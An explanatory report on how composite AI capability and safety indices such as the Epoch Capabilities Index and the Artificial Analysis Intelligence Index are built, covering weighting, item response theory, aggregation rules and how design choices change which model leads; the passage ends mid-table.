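# Pre-registration and independent construction of AI capability and safety metrics

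## What an AI index is and which disputes it is asked to decide

An AI index is a single number that summarizes an AI model's results on many different tests. Companies, researchers and governments use these numbers to rank models, track progress from year to year and compare countries, but the numbers do not always agree. In May 2026 CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, the most capable models of the day. CAISI read the developer's own results as showing a lag of only about two months, while DeepSeek (2026) described a lag of roughly three to six months in reasoning. Each side had test scores to cite. Whether an index can settle such a disagreement depends on how it was built, and sometimes the two sides end up disagreeing about the design instead.

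### From a test to an index

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. In GSM8K, a well-known benchmark, a model gives short answers to grade-school math word problems and earns credit for each answer that exactly matches the correct one. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) explains that the problems and the matching rule stand in for multi-step mathematical reasoning, which is what the benchmark is meant to measure.

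General capability and safety are constructs, qualities that nobody can observe directly. The builder of a test therefore has to choose observable quantities to represent them, a choice called operationalisation. For instance, a builder might operationalise safety as the share of harmful requests that a model refuses.

A metric can be far from the quality it is meant to measure. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models. About 78% of the articles defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions concerned something with many possible meanings or no clear one. Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, distinguish scoring from measuring with the example of one model that gets 86% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and another that gets 84%. Calling the first model more capable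 requires knowing what MMLU measures, whether that is one quality or several, whether other questions from the same fields would give the same order, and how much of the two-point gap is noise. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, warn that evaluators sometimes confuse the quality with the metric, and then cannot ask whether the metric suits the quality.

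A composite index is a single number computed from the results of several benchmarks or other indicators. Two come up often in arguments about AI. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which it fits with a statistical model inspired by educational testing. The firm Artificial Analysis publishes the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which is an average of scores with fixed weights.

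Each benchmark in an index is a component, and its weight is the share it contributes. Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 tasks that a model carries out through a computer's command line, has a weight of 10% in version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 59.1% on it and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 52.0%, so Astra's seven-point lead on the test was worth about 0.7 points in the index. The two models tied at 53 overall because Fable 5.1 did better on other components, including AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects with a weight of 15%.

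### Why people combine benchmarks

A single benchmark stops separating the best models once they answer nearly every question correctly, and researchers then call it saturated. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* gives GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, as the prime example. In the CAISI evaluation, four models scored between 87% and 96% on GPQA's Diamond version, but between 41% and 78% on a private test of moving software from one programming language to another.

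A test can also be too hard to distinguish between models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the ECI, gives the example of GPT and GPT-2, two early OpenAI models. Both would score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much better. WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, is too easy to distinguish between two far more recent OpenAI models, which would both score almost perfectly. Each benchmark can only distinguish between models within a narrow range of ability, and combining several covers a wider range.

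Models are also tested on different benchmarks. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, found that 11 developers highlighted 231 benchmarks when they announced 139 models in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% were used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in the announcement of only one model. The announcements of two models may therefore have hardly any benchmarks in common. Independent collections are also incomplete. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs, even after dropping every model with three scores or fewer.

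Users of evaluations also want a single answer. A company choosing a system gets no help from a test on which every leading model scores in the nineties, as VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* noted, and it does not want to read forty tables. Governments use evaluations to decide where to intervene, and Carro and colleagues see a risk that officials will rely on selectively reported results. An index that covers many tests seems to protect against that.

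Statisticians who rank countries have argued over this trade-off for decades. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) grants that a single figure is easier to read than many separate ones and makes change over time easier to follow. It also warns that a composite can hide a serious failing in one area behind good results in another, that it can invite simplistic conclusions, and that people can misuse it to support a policy they already want. The handbook describes a school of "non-aggregators", who would publish only the separate indicators because they regard any weighting as arbitrary. It recommends using composites to start a discussion, though people in AI often use them to settle disputes.

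### Four disputes

People most often use an AI index to decide which model leads. On 4 September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced a revised Intelligence Index with Claude Fable 5.1 in first place and GPT-6 Astra behind it. Five days later, with one component replaced and another upgraded, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a tie. GPT-6 Astra led on several components but did worse than its predecessor on one, a test of tasks from 44 occupations. A buyer with a particular job in mind might reasonably care more about that result than about the overall score.

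People also disagree about whether progress has sped up. Ho and colleagues estimated that the best models gained about 0.55 units a year on their scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.67. A gain of 0.55 units is roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They proposed using the scale to detect sudden acceleration, which some researchers expect once AI systems do much of AI research. But whether a trend bends upwards depends on which gains in capability count as equal on the scale.

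The dispute over DeepSeek V4 Pro is part of a longer one about how far Chinese models lag behind American ones, and how far open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, lag behind closed ones. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* cites estimates of an American lead of roughly seven months, compared with the other estimates of two, three to six, and eight months. The two comparisons overlap because many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, but American firms such as Nvidia also release open-weight models.

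The last dispute is whether models are getting safer or only more capable, and people also disagree about what counts as safety. Bean and colleagues found that benchmarks for alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour fits what people intend, are often meant to measure contested concepts such as "harmlessness". On 1 December 2026 Artificial Analysis introduced a Safety Index, which combines four public tests with one of the firm's own and gives higher scores to models that refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Someone who worries mainly about models that deceive their users could accept every score in the index and still not know whether models are getting safer.

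### The choices open to an index-builder

The OECD handbook divides building a composite index into ten steps, from defining the concept to drawing the chart. For AI indices, the six decisions that matter most are which tests to include, how to run them, how to score the answers, how to weight the components, what scale to use, and when to publish.

According to the handbook, the choice of tests can be quite subjective, since there may be no single definitive set. The choice can unintentionally favour one developer over another. When Ho and colleagues compared actual scores with those their scale predicted, several of Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. An index with many coding tests and few image tests will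 therefore favour Claude. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the Intelligence Index consists mainly of text in English, and the firm tests speech and other languages separately.

The same model can score differently on the same test depending on who runs it. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* traces much of the variation to the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions and runs it through a task. On SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold alone shifted scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking. Scores on simpler tests vary less with the setup. On GPQA Diamond, one open-weight model scored between 74% and 80% under various prompts and settings, a spread within the range of chance for a test of only 198 questions. The set of tasks can also differ. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*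 records that OpenAI reported SWE-bench Verified results on 477 of the 500 tasks, whereas Google seems to have used all of them.

The choice of scoring method also affects results. AutomationBench-AA, another component of the Intelligence Index, tests models on office workflows. Artificial Analysis gives partial credit for each completed objective, but zero for any task in which the model breaks a rule. GPT-6 Astra scores 68.5% by that method and 41.6% if only fully completed workflows count. Many tests also rely on another AI model to grade the answers, and a change in grading can shift scores slightly, but enough to break a tie. After Artificial Analysis changed its grading in August 2026, it reported that most models moved by less than a point on the index and that one rose by 2.7 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

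Index builders publish their category weights, but the effect of those weights also depends on how the builders drew the categories. Version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index gave coding 20%, while version 5.0.1 gives coding and each of its three other categories 25%. Even equal weights depend on where the category boundaries fall. CAISI weighted five domains equally, but abstract reasoning contained one benchmark and mathematics contained three, so the abstract reasoning benchmark counted three times as much as each mathematics benchmark.

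The scale is largely a matter of convention. Ho and colleagues note that one can add a constant to every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty, or rescale both and adjust the slopes to match, without changing the fit to the data. The ECI fixes its units by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and it places all other models relative to those two. A number of points therefore means little without its scale. *Frontier Lag (2026)*, an audit of how academic papers represent AI capability, set its cut-off for a large capability gap at 12 points on the ECI, equivalent to 94.7 on Chatbot Arena, a ranking from users' votes, and 5.0 on the Intelligence Index. The audit also repeated its analysis on those two other scales, and the main findings it rechecked kept the same direction. This is a sensitivity analysis, which recomputes a result under other reasonable choices to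 see whether the conclusion holds.

Timing matters because builders revise their indices while developers are still competing. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 60. On version 4.3 the model scored 50, and a reader comparing the two scores without checking the versions would think it had got worse. The firm explained in September that it had held back changes to keep the index stable through several big launches, then brought some forward because frontier models were improving so fast. It dropped GPQA Diamond as saturated and doubled the weight of tests with questions or answers that developers cannot see. These are good reasons, but the firm announced the changes and the new ranking in the same notice.

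This freedom would do less harm if builders had to choose before seeing any results and accept the outcome. If each of the six decisions has three defensible options, there are 729 possible indices, and a builder who has seen the results can pick one that puts a favoured model first and still defend every choice in good conscience. This can happen without bad faith, because people tend to recheck the settings when a result surprises them and leave them alone when it does not. Baack and colleagues concluded that the benchmarks in developers' announcements now work less as standard measuring tools than as flexible material for a story of progress. CAISI stated that it had committed to its overall set of benchmarks beforehand and had not selected them by their results.

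The people who build an index cannot be completely blind to model scores. They need scores to spot a saturated test, and CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's published result on GPQA Diamond to make sure it was running the model correctly.

There are three common proposals for limiting the builder's freedom. A builder can state the assumptions behind an index, such as the claim that one number can represent general capability, so that others can dispute or replace them. A builder can also pre-register the work, which means putting the question, measures and analysis in a dated public record before anyone knows the results. Or people with no stake in the outcome, or several teams working separately, can construct the index.

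## How a capability index is built

Artificial Analysis averages a model's test results with fixed weights. For the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI treats capability as a hidden ability, much as exam boards treat a student's ability, and estimates the value that best explains the scores. Most of the builder's judgements are easy to see in a weighted average, but some of those behind the ECI are harder to find because they follow from the data and the fitting method and are not in any published list.

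### Choosing tests and collecting scores

The Intelligence Index has nine components, which Artificial Analysis replaces as models improve. Epoch AI uses more benchmarks. Its *Overview* gave a total of 41 in mid-2026, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced seven more in July. The full list includes GPQA Diamond, FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified, as well as WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. According to its *FAQ*, Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. It also added a set of older benchmarks, because a wide range of difficulty makes the estimates more precise.

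The method of combining scores also limits which tests can be included. The ECI needs scores between 0 and 1, so Epoch left out tests such as WebDev Arena, which compare models head-to-head and give them Elo ratings, which have no upper limit. Artificial Analysis uses one such test but converts its ratings to a fixed range.

The two organisations also get their scores differently. Artificial Analysis runs every test itself, with the same prompts and limits for all models, and on many tests it averages several attempts. This gives it control over the conditions, but its results can differ from those of a test's creators. For example, on GDP.pdf, a test of long professional documents, Artificial Analysis sends models extracted text and page images, while Surge AI, which created the test, sends the raw PDF file. Artificial Analysis also uses a different AI model as judge, and it warns readers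 not to compare the two sets of scores directly.

Epoch combines results from its own runs, public leaderboards and model developers. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, traced the sources of 4,605 scores in Epoch's database. Epoch had produced 23.3% of them, independent leaderboards 33.9% and the models' developers 26.0%, while 16.8% had no stated source. Developers may publish only their best results, which Epoch concedes could bias the index. To reduce the problem, it relies on its own runs and the independent leaderboards, since both report results whether or not they are favorable.

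The builders of an index also have to decide which version of a model a score describes. Many models now have effort settings, which control how long they work on a problem before answering. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, gives the example of Claude Opus 5.5, which gained 23 points on the Intelligence Index between its lowest and highest settings, while the average cost of a task rose from $0.98 to $10.04. Artificial Analysis lists the settings separately. Epoch publishes one ECI value per model, using the model's best score on each benchmark at any setting. The ECI therefore describes what a model can do regardless of cost, and the scores behind a single value may come from several settings.

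### The weighted average

A weighted average multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results:

Index = 100 × (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ)

Each s is a model's score on one component, from 0 to 1, and each w is that component's weight. The weights add up to 1. Version 5.0.1 of the Intelligence Index, current since November 2026, has these components:

| Category | Component | What the model does | Tasks or questions | Weight |
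|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work (25%) | AA-Briefcase | Long office projects | 91 | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Office workflows across several apps | 657 | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | Answers from long professional documents | 100 | 5% |
| Coding (25%) | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to real open-source software | 132 | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tasks on the command line | 66 | 10% |
| Science (25%) | Terminal-Bench-Science | Research workflows on the command line | 70 | 15% |
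| | CritPt v2, hard subset | Physics research problems | 40 | 10% |
| General (25%) | AA-Omniscience | Factual questions | 3,000 | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond | Expert questions in many fields | 1,000 | 10% |

From AA-Omniscience, the index takes the share of correct answers, with a weight of 10%, and a score for not making up answers, with a weight of 5%. The index therefore rewards a model for responding "I don't know" instead of making up an answer.

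A model's score is the percentage of available credit it earns after weighting, so the maximum is 100. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

The weights reflect someone's judgment about what matters, since no test result could show that science should count exactly as much as coding. They also determine how much strength in one area makes up for weakness in another. A model that loses ten percentage points on HLE-Diamond can make up the loss by gaining ten on CritPt, because both have a weight of 10%.

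The published weights apply to whole tests, so the weight of a single question depends on how many questions the test has. CritPt has 40 problems and HLE-Diamond has 1,000 questions, but the two tests have equal weight, so each CritPt problem counts 25 times as much. A model gains one point on the index by solving four more CritPt problems or answering 100 more HLE-Diamond questions correctly. The choice of the 40 CritPt problems therefore matters a good deal. They are the hard subset of CritPt v2's 70 problems, which remains after removing the 30 that seven frontier models had solved in all five attempts.

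Putting scores on a common scale can also change how much each component affects the index. Most components are already shares of tasks completed or of credit earned, but AA-Briefcase produces Elo ratings. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from a model's rating, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. GPT-5.5 at its medium setting has a fixed rating of 1,000, which becomes a score of 0.25. A lead of 100 rating points becomes 0.05, which is worth 0.75 points on the index at the component's published weight of 15%. If the firm divided by 1,000 instead, the same lead would be worth 1.5 points at the same published weight. The firm says it may update these numbers as models improve.

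A weighted average needs a score for every model on every component, or a rule for filling the gaps. It also cannot show progress over several years, because values from different versions of the index are not comparable. Artificial Analysis now publishes a second index, the Progress Index, for that purpose. The firm's *AI Trends* describes it as an estimate of general capability based on item response theory, the family of statistical models behind the ECI. IT之家 reports that the Progress Index covers the main language models released since November 2022 and that its design draws on Epoch's method. The firm still uses the Intelligence Index to compare the best current models.

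### Estimating a hidden ability

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) argues that an aggregate score, such as an average, is not an estimate of what a model can do, because it also depends on the benchmark. A score of 80% might mean that the model is strong or that the test is easy. Item response theory separates the two by estimating the test-takers' ability and the questions' difficulty together. Educational researchers developed it to compare students who had taken different exams.

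The ECI applies the same idea to AI models and benchmarks. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is:

expected score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. The slope α describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, following an S-shaped curve.

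When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, C − D is zero and the expected score is 50%. If the slope α is 0.1 and the model is 10 points above the benchmark's difficulty, α(C − D) is 1 and the expected score is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. A model 20 points above would score about 88%, and one 30 points above about 95%. The first ten points above the benchmark's difficulty add 23 percentage points to the score, and the third ten add only seven.

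Because the curve flattens at both ends, equal gains in score do not represent equal gains in capability. On this benchmark, going from 50% to 53% takes about one point of capability, while going from 95% to 98% takes more than nine. An average would treat the two gains alike. The flattening also makes a benchmark uninformative once models saturate it, because a large difference in capability then produces hardly any difference in score.

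The slope varies a lot from one benchmark to another. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same estimated difficulty, 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI a slope of 0.21. Epoch's table shows what follows for models of different capability:

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

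When two models' capabilities are both close to ARC-AGI's difficulty, ARC-AGI separates them more sharply than WeirdML does, but WeirdML is useful over a wider range of capabilities.

The one-parameter model, a simpler version of item response theory, gives every question the same slope. Under that assumption, WeirdML and ARC-AGI would have identical curves, and the differences in the table would count as noise. One advantage of equal slopes is that if everyone answers the same questions, people are ranked by the number they get right, so anyone can check the ranking by counting. If slopes differ, two students with the same number of correct answers can receive different ability estimates, because a correct answer to a question with a steep slope counts for more.

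Item response theory normally uses a record of which questions each person got right. For the ECI, Ho and colleagues instead used each model's average score on a whole benchmark, because they wanted to cover as many tests as possible and results for individual questions are unavailable for many benchmarks. Their method treats a benchmark with thousands of questions as a single exam question.

### Comparing models that took different tests

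The main advantage of this approach is that it can compare models that have taken none of the same tests. Suppose Model A took only test X, Model B took only test Y, and both scored 50%. We can't tell from those scores alone which model is better. Now suppose a third model took both tests and scored 73% on X and 27% on Y, and that both tests have a slope of 0.1.

The third model's capability must then be 10 points above the difficulty of X and 10 points below the difficulty of Y, so Y is 20 points harder than X. Model A scored 50% on X, so its capability equals the difficulty of X. Model B's capability equals the difficulty of Y. Model B is therefore 20 points more capable than Model A, and the formula predicts a score of about 88% for Model B on X.

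This comparison is only as reliable as the link between the two tests. Suppose the third model's developer had trained it on questions much like those in Y, and it scored 50% on Y instead of 27%. Test Y would then seem only 10 points harder than X, and Model B's lead over Model A would shrink by half, though neither model had changed. A real fit uses many links, so one odd result distorts it less. It must also estimate the slopes, which requires several models at different capability levels.

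For this reason, Epoch AI requires a minimum amount of data for each model. The *FAQ* mentions four benchmark results, but the current method is stricter and requires at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% are weak evidence of how capable a model is. Epoch AI also keeps the extreme scores of models that meet this requirement.

Ho and colleagues estimated a capability for each model and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark, fitting all 255 unknowns together to 1,324 scores. They started every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then had a computer adjust the values to minimize the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. They put no information about release dates or computing power into the fit, so the upward trend in their results did not come from an assumption that newer models are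 better.

The current ECI uses the same curve, but Epoch now fits it with Bayesian statistics, which give a range of plausible values for each capability, difficulty and slope instead of a single best estimate. The method allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others and assumes less noise when scores are close to 0% or 100%. Epoch reports the average of the plausible values for a model's capability as its ECI, along with a 90% interval.

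### Fixing the units

Ho and colleagues fixed the zero point and unit of their scale by setting the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high effort setting, had 2.65.

The published index uses its two anchor models instead, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 (at its medium setting) at 150. For any other model the conversion from the raw estimate is:

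ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C_Sonnet) / (C_GPT-5 − C_Sonnet)

In the original paper, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a raw capability of 1.81, and OpenAI's o3 had 2.51. If the anchors were that Claude model and GPT-5 at its high setting, o3 would be five-sixths of the way from Claude to GPT-5 and would have an ECI of about 147.

The anchors have no margin of error because their scores are fixed by definition, and every other interval describes a model's position relative to them. Epoch AI has published scores for several past record-setting models. GPT-4 scored 126.2, with an interval from 120.8 to 130.1. The September 2024 version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 132.7, with an interval from 128.5 to 133.8. Gemini was probably better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the data did not rule out the opposite order.

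A model's score can also change even if nobody retests the model. Epoch AI fits all the data together, so a new benchmark or a new result for one model can shift the estimates for others. Epoch says these shifts are usually slight and that it may revisit the anchors in future.

Zhu built a similar scale differently, using GPQA Diamond to set the units and ten benchmarks that spanned older and newer models to link the generations. Zhu then used the scale to estimate how fast quality-adjusted AI prices had fallen. Six of the ten linking benchmarks showed signs that newer models might have seen the questions in training. Leaving those six out hardly changed the ranking of models, with a rank correlation of 0.998, where 1 would mean an identical order. But it changed the distances between models enough to substantially reduce the estimated yearly fall in prices under two of the three statistical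 treatments. An index can therefore rank models reliably but measure the distances between them much less reliably. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes a broader version of this complaint, comparing the ECI to IQ, where the size of a point also depends on modelling assumptions.

### Weights in a latent-ability model

Epoch publishes no percentage weights for the components of the ECI, and it describes benchmark difficulty as inferred from the data and "not set by hand". The components still have weights, which depend on which benchmarks Epoch includes, the slopes and noise levels estimated in the fit, and the capability of the model being scored.

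WeirdML and ARC-AGI, for example, both have a difficulty of 145.4. For a model at that level, one extra ECI point raises the expected score by about five percentage points on ARC-AGI and two on WeirdML, so an ARC-AGI result gives a more precise estimate of the model's capability unless the test is much noisier. For a model at 170, one extra point adds about 0.1 percentage points on ARC-AGI, where the model should already score above 99%, and about 0.9 on WeirdML. In a least-squares fit like that of Ho and colleagues, WeirdML would then have far more influence on the estimate. The current method restores some of the influence of extreme scores because it treats them as less noisy.

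One advantage over fixed percentages is that as models saturate a benchmark, its influence on the comparison between them tends to fade without anyone having to remove it. The drawback is that a reader who thinks coding counts for too much cannot look up its share and propose another. They would have to change the list of benchmarks and refit the model, which is possible because Epoch publishes its code.

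The choice of benchmarks matters because each one enters the index separately. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would in effect double its weight in the fit, even though the questions and answers were the same. The same thing happens less visibly when researchers publish five coding benchmarks and one test of spatial reasoning, and an index includes all six. The meaning of general capability then depends partly on what researchers find easy or fashionable to test. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their own collection probably leaned towards mathematics and reasoning, and suggest that users who disagree with it could choose their own benchmarks or give more weight to those they trust.

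### One ability or several

The ECI formula assumes that each model has a single capability. Ho and colleagues say this is false of AI models, and that they chose it to see how far the simplest approach would go. A weighted average does not need this assumption because it can combine unrelated skills, as a decathlon score does. People who dislike the result can argue about the weights. A latent-ability model implies that the tests measure something in common, so evidence can count against it.

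A good deal of evidence supports a common factor. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks ranked models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. Benchmarks in different categories agreed nearly as well (0.68) as those in the same category (0.79). Ho and colleagues also checked their capability estimates against time horizons, the research organisation METR's measure of how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete at a given success rate. They fitted the relationship on about 60% of the models that had both measures and tested it on the rest. The capability estimates accounted for 85% of the variation in time horizons (on a logarithmic scale), compared with 75% for GPQA Diamond scores alone.

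These figures may overstate the strength of the common factor. AI models have improved at almost everything over time, so a model from 2025 will usually beat one from 2023 on any two tests, even if the skills tested are unrelated. Epoch AI notes that benchmarks with sparse data over a wide range of years show higher correlations for this reason. The long-run correlation is a poor guide to whether two tests will rank models released in the same month the same way, which is what people choosing between those models need to know. When Artificial Analysis released version 5 of its index in October 2026, IT之家 noted that no model led on all nine tests. Claude Opus 5.5 was first on three, GPT-6 Astra on two, and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro led on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

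Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for further dimensions in Epoch's own data using principal component analysis, a method that searches for the few weighted sums of scores that account for most of the differences between models. The first component accounted for about half the variance and gave fairly similar positive weights to tests of science, mathematics and coding, as a measure of general capability should.

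The second component was much smaller and only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer or doing office work, and relatively bad at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, hence the name "Claudiness". Missing scores had to be filled in from similar models, so the exact proportions should be treated with some caution. But the pattern fits the gaps that Ho and colleagues found between predicted and actual scores, as well as Anthropic's known emphasis on coding.

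Epoch AI offers two explanations for why one dimension dominates. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability drives performance on all kinds of tasks, so improving it improves them all. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Claudiness is weak evidence for the contingent world, and developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence.

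In a deep world, a high ECI is a good reason to expect strong performance on untested tasks. In a contingent world, it is mainly evidence that the developer worked on the kinds of tasks in the index, and a firm that concentrated on one field could make the single number misleading quite quickly.

In 2026 researchers extended Epoch's method from one ability per model to four, partly to place humans on the same scale. Most people find the puzzles in ARC-AGI easy and do little better than chance on the science questions in GPQA, while many AI models show the opposite pattern, so no single order of difficulty can fit both. Each benchmark now has a separate weight for each ability. The researchers named the abilities after the tests that depended on them most: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and an older style of question answering.

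The four-ability version predicted left-out scores considerably better than the single scale did, but it relied far more on assumptions added by the researchers. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and without further assumptions, repeated runs of the same fit produced different sets of abilities. The researchers therefore required experts to be at least as good as average people at every ability, and added a mild assumption that each new release in a family of models improves on the last. Even then, four runs out of ten placed some human groups and older models differently from the other six. The assumption about new releases is also a problem for measuring progress, because it partly assumes the result. Ho and colleagues had avoided this by leaving dates out.

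Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity alongside its general one, all on the same scale. A model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with a general score of 160, but less well elsewhere. Epoch warns that highly specialised models may receive a low general score even when they are very capable in their field. A laboratory choosing a model for mathematical research would therefore do better to look at the mathematics score, and a low general score could badly mislead a government worried about cyberattacks.

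## How the choice of tests and weights decides which model leads

If one model scores higher than another on every test, it leads under any set of weights. But among the best AI models, each usually scores higher on some tests and lower on others, so the order depends on the weights and on how the builder combines the scores.

### The break-even weight

Suppose models A and B have taken the same tests. Let d₁ be A's score minus B's on the first test, d₂ the same difference on the second, and so on. In a weighted average, the gap between the models is:

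A's index − B's index = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ

A leads exactly when this sum is positive. If each model wins at least one test, a builder can put either model first by giving nearly all the weight to a test that model wins.

With two tests, it is easy to find the point where the lead changes hands. Say A leads by a points on a coding test and B leads by b points on a science test. If coding has weight w, the gap is wa − (1 − w)b, which is zero when:

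w = b / (a + b)

For example, A might score 80 on coding and 60 on science, while B scores 70 and 75. Then A's lead on coding, a, is 10 points and B's lead on science, b, is 15, so the break-even weight is 60%. A leads only if coding counts for more than 60% of the index. Under equal weights B is ahead by 2.5 points, but this lead depends on the weights, and someone who cares mostly about coding has good reason to prefer A.

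The same formula works for a longer index if we treat all but one of the components as a single test. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied on the Intelligence Index in September. Terminal-Bench 4.0 makes up 10% of the index, and Astra's lead on it added 0.71 index points. If the tie was exact, Fable 5.1 must have led by an average of about 0.79 points on the other 90% of the index to offset this.

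Doubling Terminal-Bench's weight to 20%, and reducing the other weights in proportion, would put Astra ahead by about 0.8 points. Dropping the test would put Fable 5.1 ahead by the same amount. Astra's lead on the test is fewer than five of the 66 tasks. Because the published scores are whole numbers, the real gap between the models' overall scores could also be up to a point in either direction.

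### Averages, products and rank points

Two builders can agree on the tests and weights and still disagree about the leader, because there are several ways to combine scores. The usual arithmetic mean adds the scores and divides by their number. A geometric mean multiplies them and takes a root, which for two tests is the square root. The two rules can give opposite orders:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
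|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 40 | 65 | 60 |
| Model B | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 |

A leads on the arithmetic mean, which depends on differences in points, because it is 28 points ahead on test 1 and 22 behind on test 2. B leads on the geometric mean, which depends on ratios, because its score on test 2 is 55% higher than A's, while A's score on test 1 is 45% higher than B's.

Which rule is better depends on whether strength in one area should make up for weakness in another. A user who can send each task to a different model may not mind uneven performance, but a company that wants a single model for a job with many kinds of steps probably does, since one weak step can spoil the whole job. The geometric mean can be too harsh, because a zero on any component makes the whole index zero.

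One advantage of the geometric mean is that multiplying every model's score on a test by the same number leaves the order unchanged. For instance, the number by which Artificial Analysis divides AA-Briefcase ratings would have no effect on the ranking, as long as no score hit the upper limit.

Some leaderboards ignore the size of a lead and award points for rank. This avoids the problem of comparing a point on one test with a point on another, but it creates a stranger one. Suppose A beats B on three tests out of five. With only two models, and one point for each win, A leads 3 to 2. Now a third model, C, joins. It comes last on the three tests that A won and between B and A on the other two. If first place earns two points, second place one and last place none, the totals are:

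| | Tests 1–3 (points per test) | Tests 4–5 (points per test) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Model B | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Model C | 0 | 1 | 2 |

B now leads A by 7 to 6, although neither model's answers have changed and C is much worse than both overall. On each test where A lost to B, it now also loses to C, so it falls two points behind B. Voting theorists call this rule the Borda count and have long known about the flaw.

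A weighted average of raw scores avoids this problem, because A's and B's scores do not depend on C. But the problem can return if the builder rescales each test using the scores of the models that took it, for instance by giving the best model 100 and the worst zero. A very weak new model then widens the range of scores on some tests more than on others, which changes how much a lead on each test counts. Elo ratings also depend on a model's opponents. To keep its scores stable, Artificial Analysis freezes a model's AA-Briefcase rating for the index when it adds the model.

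### How often the leader changes

The examples so far show that a reversal is possible. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) reweighted a real leaderboard thousands of times to find out how common reversals are. They used data on 4,576 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard v2, which the AI company Hugging Face ran for open-weight models. The leaderboard combined six benchmarks: IFEval (instruction following), BBH and MuSR (reasoning), MATH (mathematics), GPQA (science), and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU).

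Sha and Zhao drew 10,000 random sets of weights and recorded which model came first under each. They repeated this for several degrees of freedom, from weights close to equal to weights that could put nearly everything on one or two tests. Under equal weights each benchmark counts for 16.7%. The left-hand column below gives the standard deviation of a weight around that value, which follows from the distribution they used:

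| Typical distance of a weight from 16.7% | Share of draws with a different leader |
|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 12% |
| 7 percentage points | 19% |
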